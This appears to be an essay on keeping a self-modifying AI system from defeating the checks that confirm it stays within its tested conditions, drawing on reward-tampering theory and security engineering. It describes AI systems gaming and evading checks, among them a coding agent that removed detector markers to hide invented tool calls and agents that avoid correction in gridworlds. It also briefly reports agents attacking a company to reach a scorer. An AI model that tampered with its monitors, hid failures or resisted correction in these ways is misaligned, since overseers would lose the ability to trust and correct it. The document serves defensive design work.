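# Protecting an AI system's validated envelope and its checks from the system itself

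## What has to be protected, and why the system itself is the threat

An alignment check is a set of tests that developers run to find out whether an AI system behaves as they intend, for instance whether it refuses harmful requests or keeps to its permissions. Developers run the check on one version of the system, with certain tools and kinds of task, and the result is evidence about that version under those conditions. The weights, tools, tasks and behaviour that were checked together make up the system's *validated envelope*.

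With ordinary software, the envelope stops applying when a developer ships an update, and the developer knows to test again. A *self-improver*, meaning an AI system that changes its own code, weights, prompts or tools to perform better, can leave its envelope between tests without anyone deciding that it should. One safeguard is to write down the envelope's conditions and have a program check the running system against them. This fails if the self-improver can alter the conditions or the program, and a system with permission to rewrite itself may well have that access.

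### How self-modification leaves the envelope

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-evolving agent as a policy with four changeable components, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the language model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an evolution function f takes the components, the trajectory of states and actions τ, and the feedback r, and returns new components, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). Designers choose f to maximise total utility over many tasks. Utility typically means task performance, so the objective does not require safety to stay constant.

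Every model they tested scored lower on safety benchmarks after training on data it had generated for itself. They trained two small models this way for 200 steps, testing every ten, and safety declined gradually.

The memory experiment matters more for anyone designing a check, because the weights never changed and a check of the weights alone would have found no difference. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software-repair tasks for three rounds and distilled strategies from its own attempts. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests on a benchmark of harmful code. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. No outside attacker took part. This is one agent on one benchmark, and perhaps any long block of coding advice in the context would do some of the same damage. Either way, the agent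 is working under conditions that the original check did not test.

Some self-improving systems already test each change before keeping it, but the tests often measure something other than alignment. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an external runtime keeps a self-written update only if it improves its target without worsening a set of protected cases. The paper acknowledges that its metrics measure task reliability, not value alignment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly points out that undoing a memory change when performance drops does not by itself establish that the safety attributes survive. In the survey's example, a feedback note starts as a tip about retrying with a shorter plan. After failures over missing consent, the agent rewrites it as a rule to ask for confirmation before acting on external accounts.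 A later edit that dropped the rule might well pass a performance test.

### The five parts of the arrangement

The following example is invented. A company runs a coding agent that may rewrite its scaffold (the prompts, tool code and control loop around the language model) and its adapter weights (a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model). The company has tested the agent's alignment and stored the conditions in an *envelope record* with four entries:

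- a hash of the base weights, which is a short number computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all
- a list of 12 permitted tools
- a session limit of 8 hours
- a score of 388 passes on 400 sealed test items, which the agent can neither read nor change, with an alarm below 376.

The score is a 97% pass rate, and the alarm is set at 94%, or 376 passes. If the agent's true rate is 97% and the items are independent, chance alone would take it below 376 in fewer than one run in a thousand. The agent is allowed to change its adapter and its notes in memory, and doing so leaves the other three entries (the base-weight hash, the tool list and the clock) unchanged. Only the sealed test can detect a resulting change in behaviour.

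The record has no effect unless four other parts work with it. For each part, the table gives one way that losing it defeats the arrangement.

| Part | Its job in the example | What follows if the agent can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envelope record | Holds the four entries and their limits | The alarm moves from 376 to 340. A score of 350 counts as inside, and the comparator has worked correctly. |
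| Comparator | Compares the measured state with the record and reports inside or outside | It reports "inside" for any input. The record is still accurate and has no effect. |
| Measurement | Computes the hash, lists the tools, times the session, scores the sealed test | The 400 items run on an older adapter than the one at work. A sound comparator applies sound limits to the wrong values. |
| Invocation path | Runs the comparator before a changed version starts work | The call disappears when the agent tidies its start-up code. No part gives a wrong answer, because no part runs. |
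| Response | Stops the agent when the report is "outside" | The report lands in a log file and the agent carries on. |

Loss of the invocation path is probably the easiest to overlook, because every file that an auditor might inspect is intact and the most recent report still reads "inside". The response therefore has to *fail closed*, which means halting when the report is missing or out of date, just as it does when the report reads "outside".

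Halting also has limits. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that rollback can undo only the effects included in its recovery model. The company can restore last week's adapter, but it cannot recall a message the agent has already sent to a customer. The paper recommends prior authorisation for consequential actions, along with physical or spending limits. It also holds that creating a capability must not confer authority, so the agent in the example would still need permission to use a thirteenth tool it had written.

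In the notation of Shao and colleagues, θ has four components. If f can modify the alarm threshold or the comparator's code, that threshold or code becomes another component of θ, open to the same optimisation as the prompts.

### Optimisation without malice

Suppose the example agent proposes changes to itself and keeps those that raise its coding score and pass the comparator. A change can pass because it leaves the agent inside its envelope, or because it alters one of the five parts so that the result is "inside" regardless. The step that keeps or discards changes cannot tell these cases apart, because it receives only a score and the word "inside".

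Selection on the score also favours versions that have lost the check. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 score-raising changes would take the agent outside its envelope. A line of versions with a working check gives up those 30, while a line without one keeps all 100 and so raises its score faster. This can happen without any component representing the check as an obstacle or containing anything like a wish to remove it. It does require a check-breaking change to appear among the candidates at least once, and how likely that is depends on what the agent can write to.

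Researchers have seen this happen in programs too simple to have intentions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about software that improves by random variation and selection. In one, the experimenters scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function then gave it and all its peers perfect scores because the files were missing. In the table's terms, the program removed the record and the comparator failed open.

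In another anecdote from the collection, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he timed each mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage in real time. The anecdotes were collected because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs, but they do show that it doesn't require a mind.

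Language models show much the same pattern. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Over 80 iterations, its score on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, the developers had it try to fix a fault in which the underlying model, given a very long context, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of calling the tool. The system logged special markers at each real tool call, and the detector counted a marker in the model's own text as an imitated call. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after removing the marker logging. The developers had hidden the checking functions from the agent during self-modification. They found that this sort of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, so hiding them reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

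The same paper reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in any of the generated agents. Both findings can be true, and a designer who waited for signs of ill intent before protecting the check would have acted too late in this case.

Stronger guarantees on each change do not help if they guarantee the wrong thing. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after a built-in proof searcher has proved that the rewrite increases utility. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, notes that a rewrite can be globally optimal according to the utility function even if it destroys the proof searcher. The machine therefore keeps this check only as long as doing so serves the utility function.

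A critic could fairly object to calling a system that means no harm an "adversary", since defences against an adversary take more effort than defences against mistakes. Computer security met a similar argument after manufacturers began, in the 1960s, to sell shared machines whose operating systems protected each user from the others' buggy programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, written for the US Air Force, rejected the inference that this made the machines secure, because the systems gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate penetration. Accidents happen more or less at random, while a penetrator keeps trying until a defence fails. An optimiser also keeps trying, and retains whatever worked, so it is closer to a penetrator whatever its motives. Like the user Anderson feared, a self-improving system also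 has legitimate access to the machine and the right to program it.

### The reference monitor and the comparator

The defence proposed for those shared machines, now a foundation of the field, is the *reference monitor*. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) defines it as a mechanism that validates every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list is like a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. An implementation must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

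Designers easily miss that, under the second requirement, any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to test. Anderson illustrates this with the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the day, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor was therefore part of the check, and with its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

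A reference monitor allows or denies each access before it happens, while the comparator examines the state that results from a change. The three properties still apply to the comparator, with some adaptation.

Tamper-proofing has to cover all five parts, because losing any one is enough to defeat the protection. It also has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that edits its own harness, states this principle for containment. Its fixed kernel scores the agent's solutions in a separate sandbox and never relies on the agent's report of what it ran.

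For a check to be always invoked, the designer must first decide which events should trigger it. In the example, the comparator should run before a new scaffold or adapter goes live. The 8-hour limit needs a timer that runs during the session, because a check at start-up cannot enforce it. Accumulated notes alone caused the drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, so writing to memory is a relevant event too, but running 400 test items after every note would be very slow. Any practical schedule therefore leaves intervals in which the agent's behaviour may have changed since it was last scored.

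The measurement is harder to verify than the comparator. The comparator makes four comparisons, and its code might fit on a page, but the measurement needs programs to run and grade 400 items, and each grader can contain a loophole. *Infinity Machine* identifies this as its main residual risk. Its private tests were only as good as the verifiers its operators had written, and two of those verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

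The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, software and people whose failure would break the protection. "Trusted" means that the protection depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy. For the example agent, the base includes the comparator, the storage that holds the record, the hashing program, the test runner and its graders, the operating system and processor beneath them, the staff who write the test items, and anyone with authority to change the record.

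The trusted computing base may include more than the company intended. If the scaffold calls the comparator at start-up, it belongs to the base for the same reason the GCOS III supervisor did. The agent has permission to rewrite its scaffold, so the company is relying on the agent to help guard against itself. Moving the call into a separate process that the agent cannot write to removes the whole scaffold from the base, but adds that process and the administrator who configures it.

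## What reward tampering shows about interference with checks

Write permissions determine whether a self-improver can interfere with its check, but whether it would gain from interfering depends on its objective. Researchers have studied this most closely in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to make the total as large as possible. The process that computes the reward is usually a program, sometimes with a person's judgement as an input. Like the comparator, this process exists in the same world as the agent, so a capable enough agent may be able to change it.

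Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent has a reason to do this and how a designer can take the reason away. They separate tampering from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward process but leaves the process as it was. An agent that passes a badly written test through a loophole is gaming, and one that rewrites the test is tampering. Their analysis covers only tampering, which they divide into three kinds:

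- *Reward-function tampering*: the agent changes the program that computes its reward.
- *Feedback tampering*: the agent influences the person whose judgements train the reward function, for instance by preventing them from giving feedback or by manipulating what they say.
- *Input tampering*: the agent leaves the function alone and distorts the information it receives, for instance by gluing a picture in front of a camera.

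Each has a counterpart in the arrangement that protects a validated envelope.

| Kind of tampering | Counterpart | In the example coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-function tampering | Altering the comparator or the envelope record | The alarm moves from 376 passes to 340. |
| Feedback tampering | Influencing an *amendment*, which is an authorised change to the record after new validation | The agent writes the summary that staff read before they approve a thirteenth tool, and the summary omits the tool's failures. |
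| Input tampering | Distorting the measurements | The comparator reads the tool list from a file that the agent edits. |

The invocation path and the response have no clear counterpart in reward tampering. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a reward arrives at every time step, but a comparator can fail to run, or can run without triggering a response. A designer who guarded against only the three kinds of tampering in the table would leave the invocation path and the response unprotected.

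### When interference pays

Everitt and Hutter draw each situation as a *causal influence diagram*. Its nodes are the agent's decisions, the rewards it tries to maximise, and any other variables that matter, such as the state of the world or the setting of a threshold. An arrow from X to Y means X has a causal effect on Y, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a *directed path* as a series of arrows that all point the same way.

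A decision can affect only what lies downstream of it. Changing a variable can raise the reward only if a reward lies downstream of that variable. So influencing X can be an *instrumental goal*, meaning something worth doing for the sake of the reward, only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. For the coding agent, one such path is:

edit to the record → alarm threshold → verdict → hours of running → coding score

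The agent may have an incentive to change the threshold because the threshold lies on the path. If the verdict went only to an archive that nobody consulted, the path would stop there and the agent would have nothing to gain from changing the threshold.

Arrows into a decision, unlike other arrows, represent what the agent knows when it decides. If every path from X to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from influencing X only by learning something. In the fitness example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an incentive to influence the step count or the tracker's firmware is an incentive for information, while an incentive to influence physical activity is an incentive for control. Everitt and Hutter count only incentives for control as tampering incentives.

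A path shows that an incentive is possible. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define when one actually exists. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. A post affects clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the indirect effect, they hold the post fixed and give the user the opinions that a different post would have produced. If expected clicks change, the system can raise its reward through the user's opinions. They call this an *instrumental control incentive*.

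The same calculation applies to the envelope record. Suppose an adapter scores 350 on the sealed test and the alarm limit is 376, so the comparator halts the agent. If an edit had lowered the recorded limit to 340, the same adapter would get the verdict "inside", the agent would work through its session, and its coding score would rise. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the record, equal to the value of the work that the halt would have prevented.

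Everitt and colleagues prove that their graphical criterion for this incentive is sound, meaning that no choice of numbers can produce the incentive if the diagram has no such path. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that some choice of numbers produces the incentive if the path exists. Soundness is more useful to a designer because it can rule out a motive without any estimates, provided the diagram includes every real path. A diagram drawn from the company's design documents could easily omit the start-up code through which the scaffold calls the comparator. The proofs also cover only a single decision, so to apply them to a sequence, the analyst has to fix the policy behind the later decisions, which a self-improver keeps changing.

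An incentive also does not predict what a particular agent will do. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because they indicate how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability, and they note that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and random seeds. An agent may never find a course of action that would increase its reward. It may also damage its check by accident, without any incentive to do so.

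### Rocks and diamonds

The running example in Everitt and Hutter is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from tile to tile and pushes rocks and diamonds about. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At time t the agent receives

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is a parameter equal to +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can change this in two ways. If it steps onto a parameter's tile, the parameter changes sign. If it steps onto the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, as they would if a user noticed the mistake and corrected it. The agent is tampering if it visits a parameter tile or walks around the user.

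A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, under whatever parameters are in force at the time. Its best plan is therefore to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 per step, whereas the intended reward function would give 1 − 1 = 0.

The designer wants the agent's actions to affect its reward here by changing the state of the board, but actions can also affect the reward by changing a parameter that determines it. Every remedy that Everitt and Hutter describe amounts to redrawing the diagram to remove the path through the parameter and keep the path through the state.

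### Judging the future by the present reward function

One remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the self-rewriting design that acts only on proofs. Everitt and Hutter call it *current-reward-function optimisation*. At step k, the standard agent and the modified agent maximise these sums over the remaining steps t = k+1 to m:

- standard: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
- modified: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The standard agent scores each future state with the reward parameters that will apply then, while the modified agent scores every future state with the parameters that apply now. If the modified agent considers flipping a parameter, it evaluates the resulting future using the parameter's current value, so it gains nothing from the flip itself.

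The agent's later actions will follow whatever parameters are in force at the time. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the parameters change, push them out again. Such an agent is *time-inconsistent*, and its behaviour depends on whether it accounts for this when it plans.

A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects its later actions to follow the later parameters. If the parameters change, those actions will no longer serve its present objective. Its present action therefore affects the reward, as the present function computes it, through the next parameters, the next action and the next state. This gives the agent a reason to keep the parameters as they are. On the board, it avoids both the parameter tiles and the user, and gathers rocks.

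A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions under the present parameters. This false assumption removes the path from its objective. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's earlier work on agents that people can safely interrupt. On the board, the agent heads for the rocks. A wall is to its right and the user is directly below, so the short route crosses the user's tile. The user's correction takes effect, and the agent gathers diamonds.

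That result depends partly on the layout. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor has a reason to look for the user, so it would have delivered rocks if the user had stood off its route. It would also have no reason to step around a parameter tile in its way. Removing the motive to tamper does not make accidental damage less likely, and a self-improving system can easily do such damage while tidying its own start-up code.

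### Learning what the user intends

Current-reward-function optimisation takes the reward function as given until someone changes it. A *direct learning* agent instead has to find out what the intended function is. It holds probabilities over possible intended functions and updates them on evidence from the user. It cannot tamper with the intended function, because that function is a fact about what the user wants rather than a file it could edit. If the agent understands how the evidence arises, corrupting the evidence would only leave it less well informed. On the board, it goes straight to the user if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy.

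A *counterfactual* agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Suppose that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, so it predicts that the parameters would have ended up rewarding diamonds under this policy. It therefore gathers diamonds. Tampering gains it nothing, because its actions now cannot change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

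The table gives the best plan for each design. The last column shows the reward per step under the intended reward function, for a simplified board with one rock and one diamond.

| Design | Best plan | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects both objects | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects the rock | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | Crosses the user's tile on its way and collects the diamond | +1 |
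| Direct learning | Visits the user at once and collects the diamond | +1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction and collects the diamond | +1 |

The TI-considering agent has no incentive to tamper with its parameters, yet it does worse than the standard agent that tampers freely, because it started with the wrong objective and protected that objective from correction.

Everitt and Hutter point out that both learning designs can require a lot of computation, and that an agent that seeks more information can cause harm in doing so, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. Direct learning also depends heavily on the designer's model of how the user's evidence relates to what the user wants. If that model is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative and disregard it. That would be a serious fault in any system governed by a check, because a halt has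 to work even when the agent believes the halt is a mistake.

The counterfactual agent can disregard a correction that nobody would have made under the harmless policy. Suppose the coding agent does something alarming and the company tightens its envelope record in response. Under the harmless policy, the company would not have tightened the record, so a counterfactual agent would have grounds to keep following the old one. Everitt and Hutter suggest an agent that learns the intended function but plans in the TI-ignoring way for changes to the learning process itself. If the learning process causes trouble, the user can replace it and the agent has no reason to resist.

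Feedback tampering also has a remedy that does not require the agent to model the user. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can influence every feedback mechanism. Their agent learns from a supervisor's approval of particular actions, but the action it submits for approval is drawn separately from the action it carries out. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore does not systematically raise its own rating. They show that the agent's incentives stay aligned for a natural class of corruptions, and the method scaled to complex 3D environments. For an envelope record, the equivalent would be for staff to judge an amendment on evidence that the agent did not select.

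### Remedies for distorted inputs

Even a correct reward function that the agent cannot change can give the wrong reward if the agent distorts its inputs. In another version of the board, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only the four tiles to the agent's upper right. Special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view, and the fakes stay in the view as the agent moves. The agent gets the highest reward by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

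An agent that tampers with a camera it shares with the reward function can no longer see properly. Everitt and Hutter note that this discourages tampering somewhat, but not when the agent and the reward function have separate inputs. A comparator usually has inputs separate from the agent's. The coding agent does not need the sealed-test score or the base-weight hash to repair software, so it loses nothing if they are wrong.

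One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. A visit to a fake-diamond tile is part of that history, so the reward function can withhold reward after it. Such a function exists for any task that some fixed policy reliably performs, because it could reward that policy and nothing else. On the small board, it would give reward only if the agent moved up once, then right, then stopped. Everitt and Hutter concede that this is useless in practice, since anyone who knew the right sequence could program it directly. A comparator can still use the idea by examining a log of what the agent did as well as its latest state. This works only if the agent cannot rewrite the log and the comparator stays in place, because the original reward function cannot penalise anything once another has replaced it.

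Another remedy, which Everitt and Hutter credit to Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's internal beliefs instead of the camera image. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens may still represent the true position of the diamonds. But its beliefs are hard to read, because the same belief can be encoded in different ways. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the model switches from one encoding to the other, a reward function built for the old encoding will encourage the opposite behaviour. The coding agent may retrain its adapter at any time, so a comparator that read its internal states would need recalibration after every change.

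### Whether the assumptions hold for a comparator

The results for the current-reward-function designs rest on three assumptions, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows:

- The reward function is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- It is *uninformative*: its settings tell the agent nothing about how the world will develop.
- It is *state-based*: the reward for a given time depends on the state at that time, and not on how the reward function is set at that time.

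If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal regarding its reward function if just the private and state-based assumptions hold. Everitt and Hutter accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts. It is useful to check each one for a comparator whose output determines whether the system keeps running.

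This kind of comparator cannot be private, because its purpose is to halt the agent, and halting the agent directly affects the world. The record affects the verdict, which affects how long the agent runs and therefore its coding score. This path never passes through the reward function, so current-reward-function optimisation does not remove it. An agent with a stable objective may value finished software repairs. Its current reward function then scores a future in which it keeps working higher than one in which the comparator stops it. The agent therefore has a strong reason to change the alarm threshold, even though it has no reason to change its objective.

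Everitt and Hutter give a related example of lost privacy. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change the function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. Like the visible reward function, the envelope record matters because of how others react to it.

The uninformative assumption fails to the extent that the agent can read the record or observe verdicts. The limits in the record show what the company tests for and how much decline it will accept, and each verdict reveals something about where the boundary lies. A TI-considering agent might alter a setting just to learn from the staff's reaction. The company can reduce this by making the record unreadable to the agent and reporting verdicts only to staff, but the agent will still learn something whenever a halt takes effect.

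The state-based assumption can hold if the designers keep the comparator's verdict out of the agent's score. In the example, the verdict is part of the criterion for success, because the agent keeps changes that raise its coding score and pass the comparator. Giving credit for a pass creates a direct path from the comparator to the reward, in addition to the path through running time, though many developers would see no harm in it.

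A designer could try to repair the private assumption by copying the TI-ignoring agent, so that the coding agent plans as if every verdict will be "inside". Its objective would then contain no path through the comparator, so the agent would have no reason to interfere with it. But the agent would also make no effort to stay within its envelope, because its plans would contain no halts to avoid, and the comparator would probably have to stop it more often.

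A further problem seems harder to solve. The remedy changes the objective the agent uses to plan, but in a self-improving system, some procedure also selects which versions to keep, based on real scores and verdicts. An agent that ignores the comparator entirely in its planning may still, by chance, produce a successor that has lost the comparator, and the procedure keeps that successor if it scores higher. For the remedy to work, the selection procedure would also have to ignore the benefits of escaping a halt, and nothing in the agent's own design can ensure this.

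### Whether a goal-preserving agent would defend its envelope

The TI-considering agent could, to some extent, guard its own alignment. It preserves its reward function and was well aligned when the company validated it, so it might keep itself aligned. It would have a reason to prevent accidental changes to its objective, and a self-improver makes many changes that could cause such accidents.

But the reward function is only one part of what determines the agent's behaviour, and the envelope record contains other things. In the example, the agent may have reason to defend the base-weight hash, because new base weights could produce a successor with different aims. The tool list restricts the agent to 12 tools, and another tool might help with its work. The 8-hour limit cuts off work that would have scored. The alarm on the sealed test protects the agent's aims only if the test measures them.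 A goal-preserving agent could therefore defend one entry in the record and have reasons to loosen the other three.

An agent with a reason to preserve its reward function can also still rewrite it freely, as long as policies optimal under the later function remain optimal under the present one. A hash of the file would flag such a rewrite even though the agent had preserved everything it had a reason to preserve.

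In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent walked around the user because the user would have corrected it, which is a fairly discouraging result for legitimate amendment. If a company validated an agent with a subtly wrong objective and later found the mistake, the agent would have a reason to avoid the correction. The same reasoning suggests that the agent would have reasons to obstruct a stricter alarm or a new objective, but would welcome a longer session or another tool. Amendments like these, which widen what the agent may do, need the most scrutiny.

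Everitt and Hutter describe the desired alternative as *corrigibility*, or cooperation with correction. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the means of correction working, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel. It is also motivated to avoid hard-to-reverse changes to itself or its environment that the user might later object to, such as creating helper agents. Helper agents are a concern for an envelope because the record does not cover a helper that the coding agent starts on another machine.

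The TI-ignoring agent tolerates correction but does nothing to support it. Everitt and Hutter say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Tolerance matters more for an envelope record, because a company can protect a file from accidental change with ordinary storage and permissions but has no comparably simple way to make an agent stop resisting correction.

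### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

These arguments concern ideal agents on small boards. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, in which a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold once removed the markers that its evaluators used to detect false tool calls.

In one case, the underlying language model made up an entire report of passing tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce such fabrications. They ran it for 150 iterations and scored each new agent on three software tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on the others.

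On each task, an agent earned up to 1 point for showing no imitated calls, which the detector identified by markers in the model's own text. An agent that showed none could earn a second point by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

One line of agents made real progress. It first improved the logging to detect imitated calls better, then tried ways to deal with them, such as deleting them from the output. It reached 1.67, equivalent to averaging 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Another agent reached the perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had replaced the marker entries with ordinary structured records of each tool's name, input and result, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer recognise them because it searched for markers that the scaffold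 had stopped writing.

This was input tampering in Everitt and Hutter's terms. The hidden checking functions were intact, but they relied on a log written by code that belonged to the agent, and hiding the functions did not protect that code.

The change also looked harmless. A comment in the new code described it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is a routine change. A rule against editing the logging would not have separated the good line of agents from the bad one, because both edited it. The tampering agent also scored higher than the honest one.

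Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that researchers caught the removal quickly because the system kept a traceable record of every modification. This resembles the history-based remedy, with human reviewers in place of the reward function. The reviewers could see the change that had altered the logs, whereas the detector checked only the latest logs. One run on three tasks cannot show how often such tampering occurs, and a quick catch in a research project does not show that reviewers would do as well with thousands of changes.

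The Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage was reliable because the agent could not edit the process that maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept that process fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they propose letting the agent modify it in future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent already make the modification procedure editable. Builders of such systems would have to protect the history of changes deliberately, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's history was protected as a side effect of the limited budget. Zhang and colleagues do suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

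In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Interest in the evaluation's scorer also seemed to drive these agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

### Where the analogy fails

Both of these cases involved a scorer, which resembles a reward function more than a comparator does. A comparator gives no reward, so an agent would gain nothing from an "inside" report itself. The agent would have a reason to tamper with the comparator only because of what the verdict allows or stops.

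Tampering with a comparator would be harder to notice than tampering with a reward function. An agent that controls its reward function can push the reward as high as it will go, and an implausibly high number may attract attention, as a perfect score after two modifications perhaps should. An agent that controls a comparator only needs it to return "inside", which an untampered comparator also returns on most days, so staff who watch the verdicts for anomalies will not find any.

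The company therefore also has some control over how much the agent stands to gain from defeating the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the validated version of the coding agent completes 50 repairs in a session and a changed version outside the envelope would complete 60. If the comparator catches the changed version and ends the session at once, the agent completes none, so defeating the check gains the agent 60 repairs. If the company instead restores the validated version after a short delay, and that version completes 48, defeating the check gains only 12. Restoring a checked version still fails closed, provided that the comparator has confirmed the version before it starts, and it gives an agent that has drifted outside its envelope much less to gain from interference.

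Some gain remains even with instant restoration, because the changed version would complete 10 more repairs than the validated one. The company allows self-modification because it wants changes that help the agent complete more repairs. As long as some of those changes lie outside the envelope, a path will run from the verdict to the score. The company cannot cut the arrow between the verdict and the agent's running time, because the protection works through that arrow.

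Designers can still block the path earlier, between the agent's actions and the parts of the arrangement. Everitt and Hutter prefer to change the agent's objective, since they do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. But their strongest results assume a private reward function, and a comparator that can halt the system is not private. The comparator's designers therefore have to rely more than designers of a reward function on keeping the agent from writing to the record, the comparator and the measurements.

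## Separating write access to the record and the comparator

Keeping an agent from writing to its own check takes four steps:

1. List everything the agent can write, directly or through something else.
2. Trace which of those writes can reach the record, the comparator, the measurements, the invocation path or the response.
3. Cut each such path, or guard it if the agent needs it for its work.
4. Make the comparator unavoidable, so that no changed version starts work without it.

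The order matters because a company can make the comparator unavoidable only on the paths it knows about.

### Listing what the agent can reach

A list of the agent's own permissions is too short, because other programs act on what the agent writes. A fuller inventory starts with W₀, the set of files, settings and services that the agent can change directly. The company then adds whatever other programs can change under the influence of that set, and repeats until nothing new appears:

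W_{n+1} = W_n ∪ {x : some program that runs or acts on an item in W_n can write x}

Suppose the example coding agent can edit the build script of the software it repairs, so the script is in W₀. The build server runs the script and can write to a shared store of software packages, so the store joins W₁. The sealed-test runner loads its libraries from that store and writes the test score, so the score joins W₂. The agent can therefore influence its own score in two steps, although no permission list gives it write access to the score.

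This calculation overestimates the agent's reach. A hashing program reads the adapter file and computes a number from it, and the agent can't control that program by changing the file unless the program has a bug. Overestimating is better than underestimating, because a harmless path only takes time to examine.

Other agents belong in the inventory even if they never exchange messages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a population of coding agents that edit their own source code. An archive keeps every variant and a record of how it worked through each task. In one kind of edit, an agent that failed a task studies the record of an agent from another lineage and adapts what it finds to its own code. The method copies no source files, so an audit of file permissions would find no path between the two agents. If one agent happened to find a way of working that skipped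 the comparator, the other could still learn it from the archive.

The table applies the first three steps to the coding agent. The *supervisor* is a small program that starts and stops the agent. It runs under its own account, and the agent cannot write to it.

| What the agent can write | How this could reach the check | Cut or guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | The start-up code calls the comparator, and an edit drops the call. | Cut: the supervisor runs the comparator before it starts the scaffold. |
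| Adapter weights | The sealed test runs on a different adapter from the one at work. | Guard: the supervisor loads only a file whose hash matches the tested file. |
| Notes in memory | The notes change behaviour but leave the base-weight hash and tool list unchanged. | Guard: the sealed test runs with the current notes loaded. |
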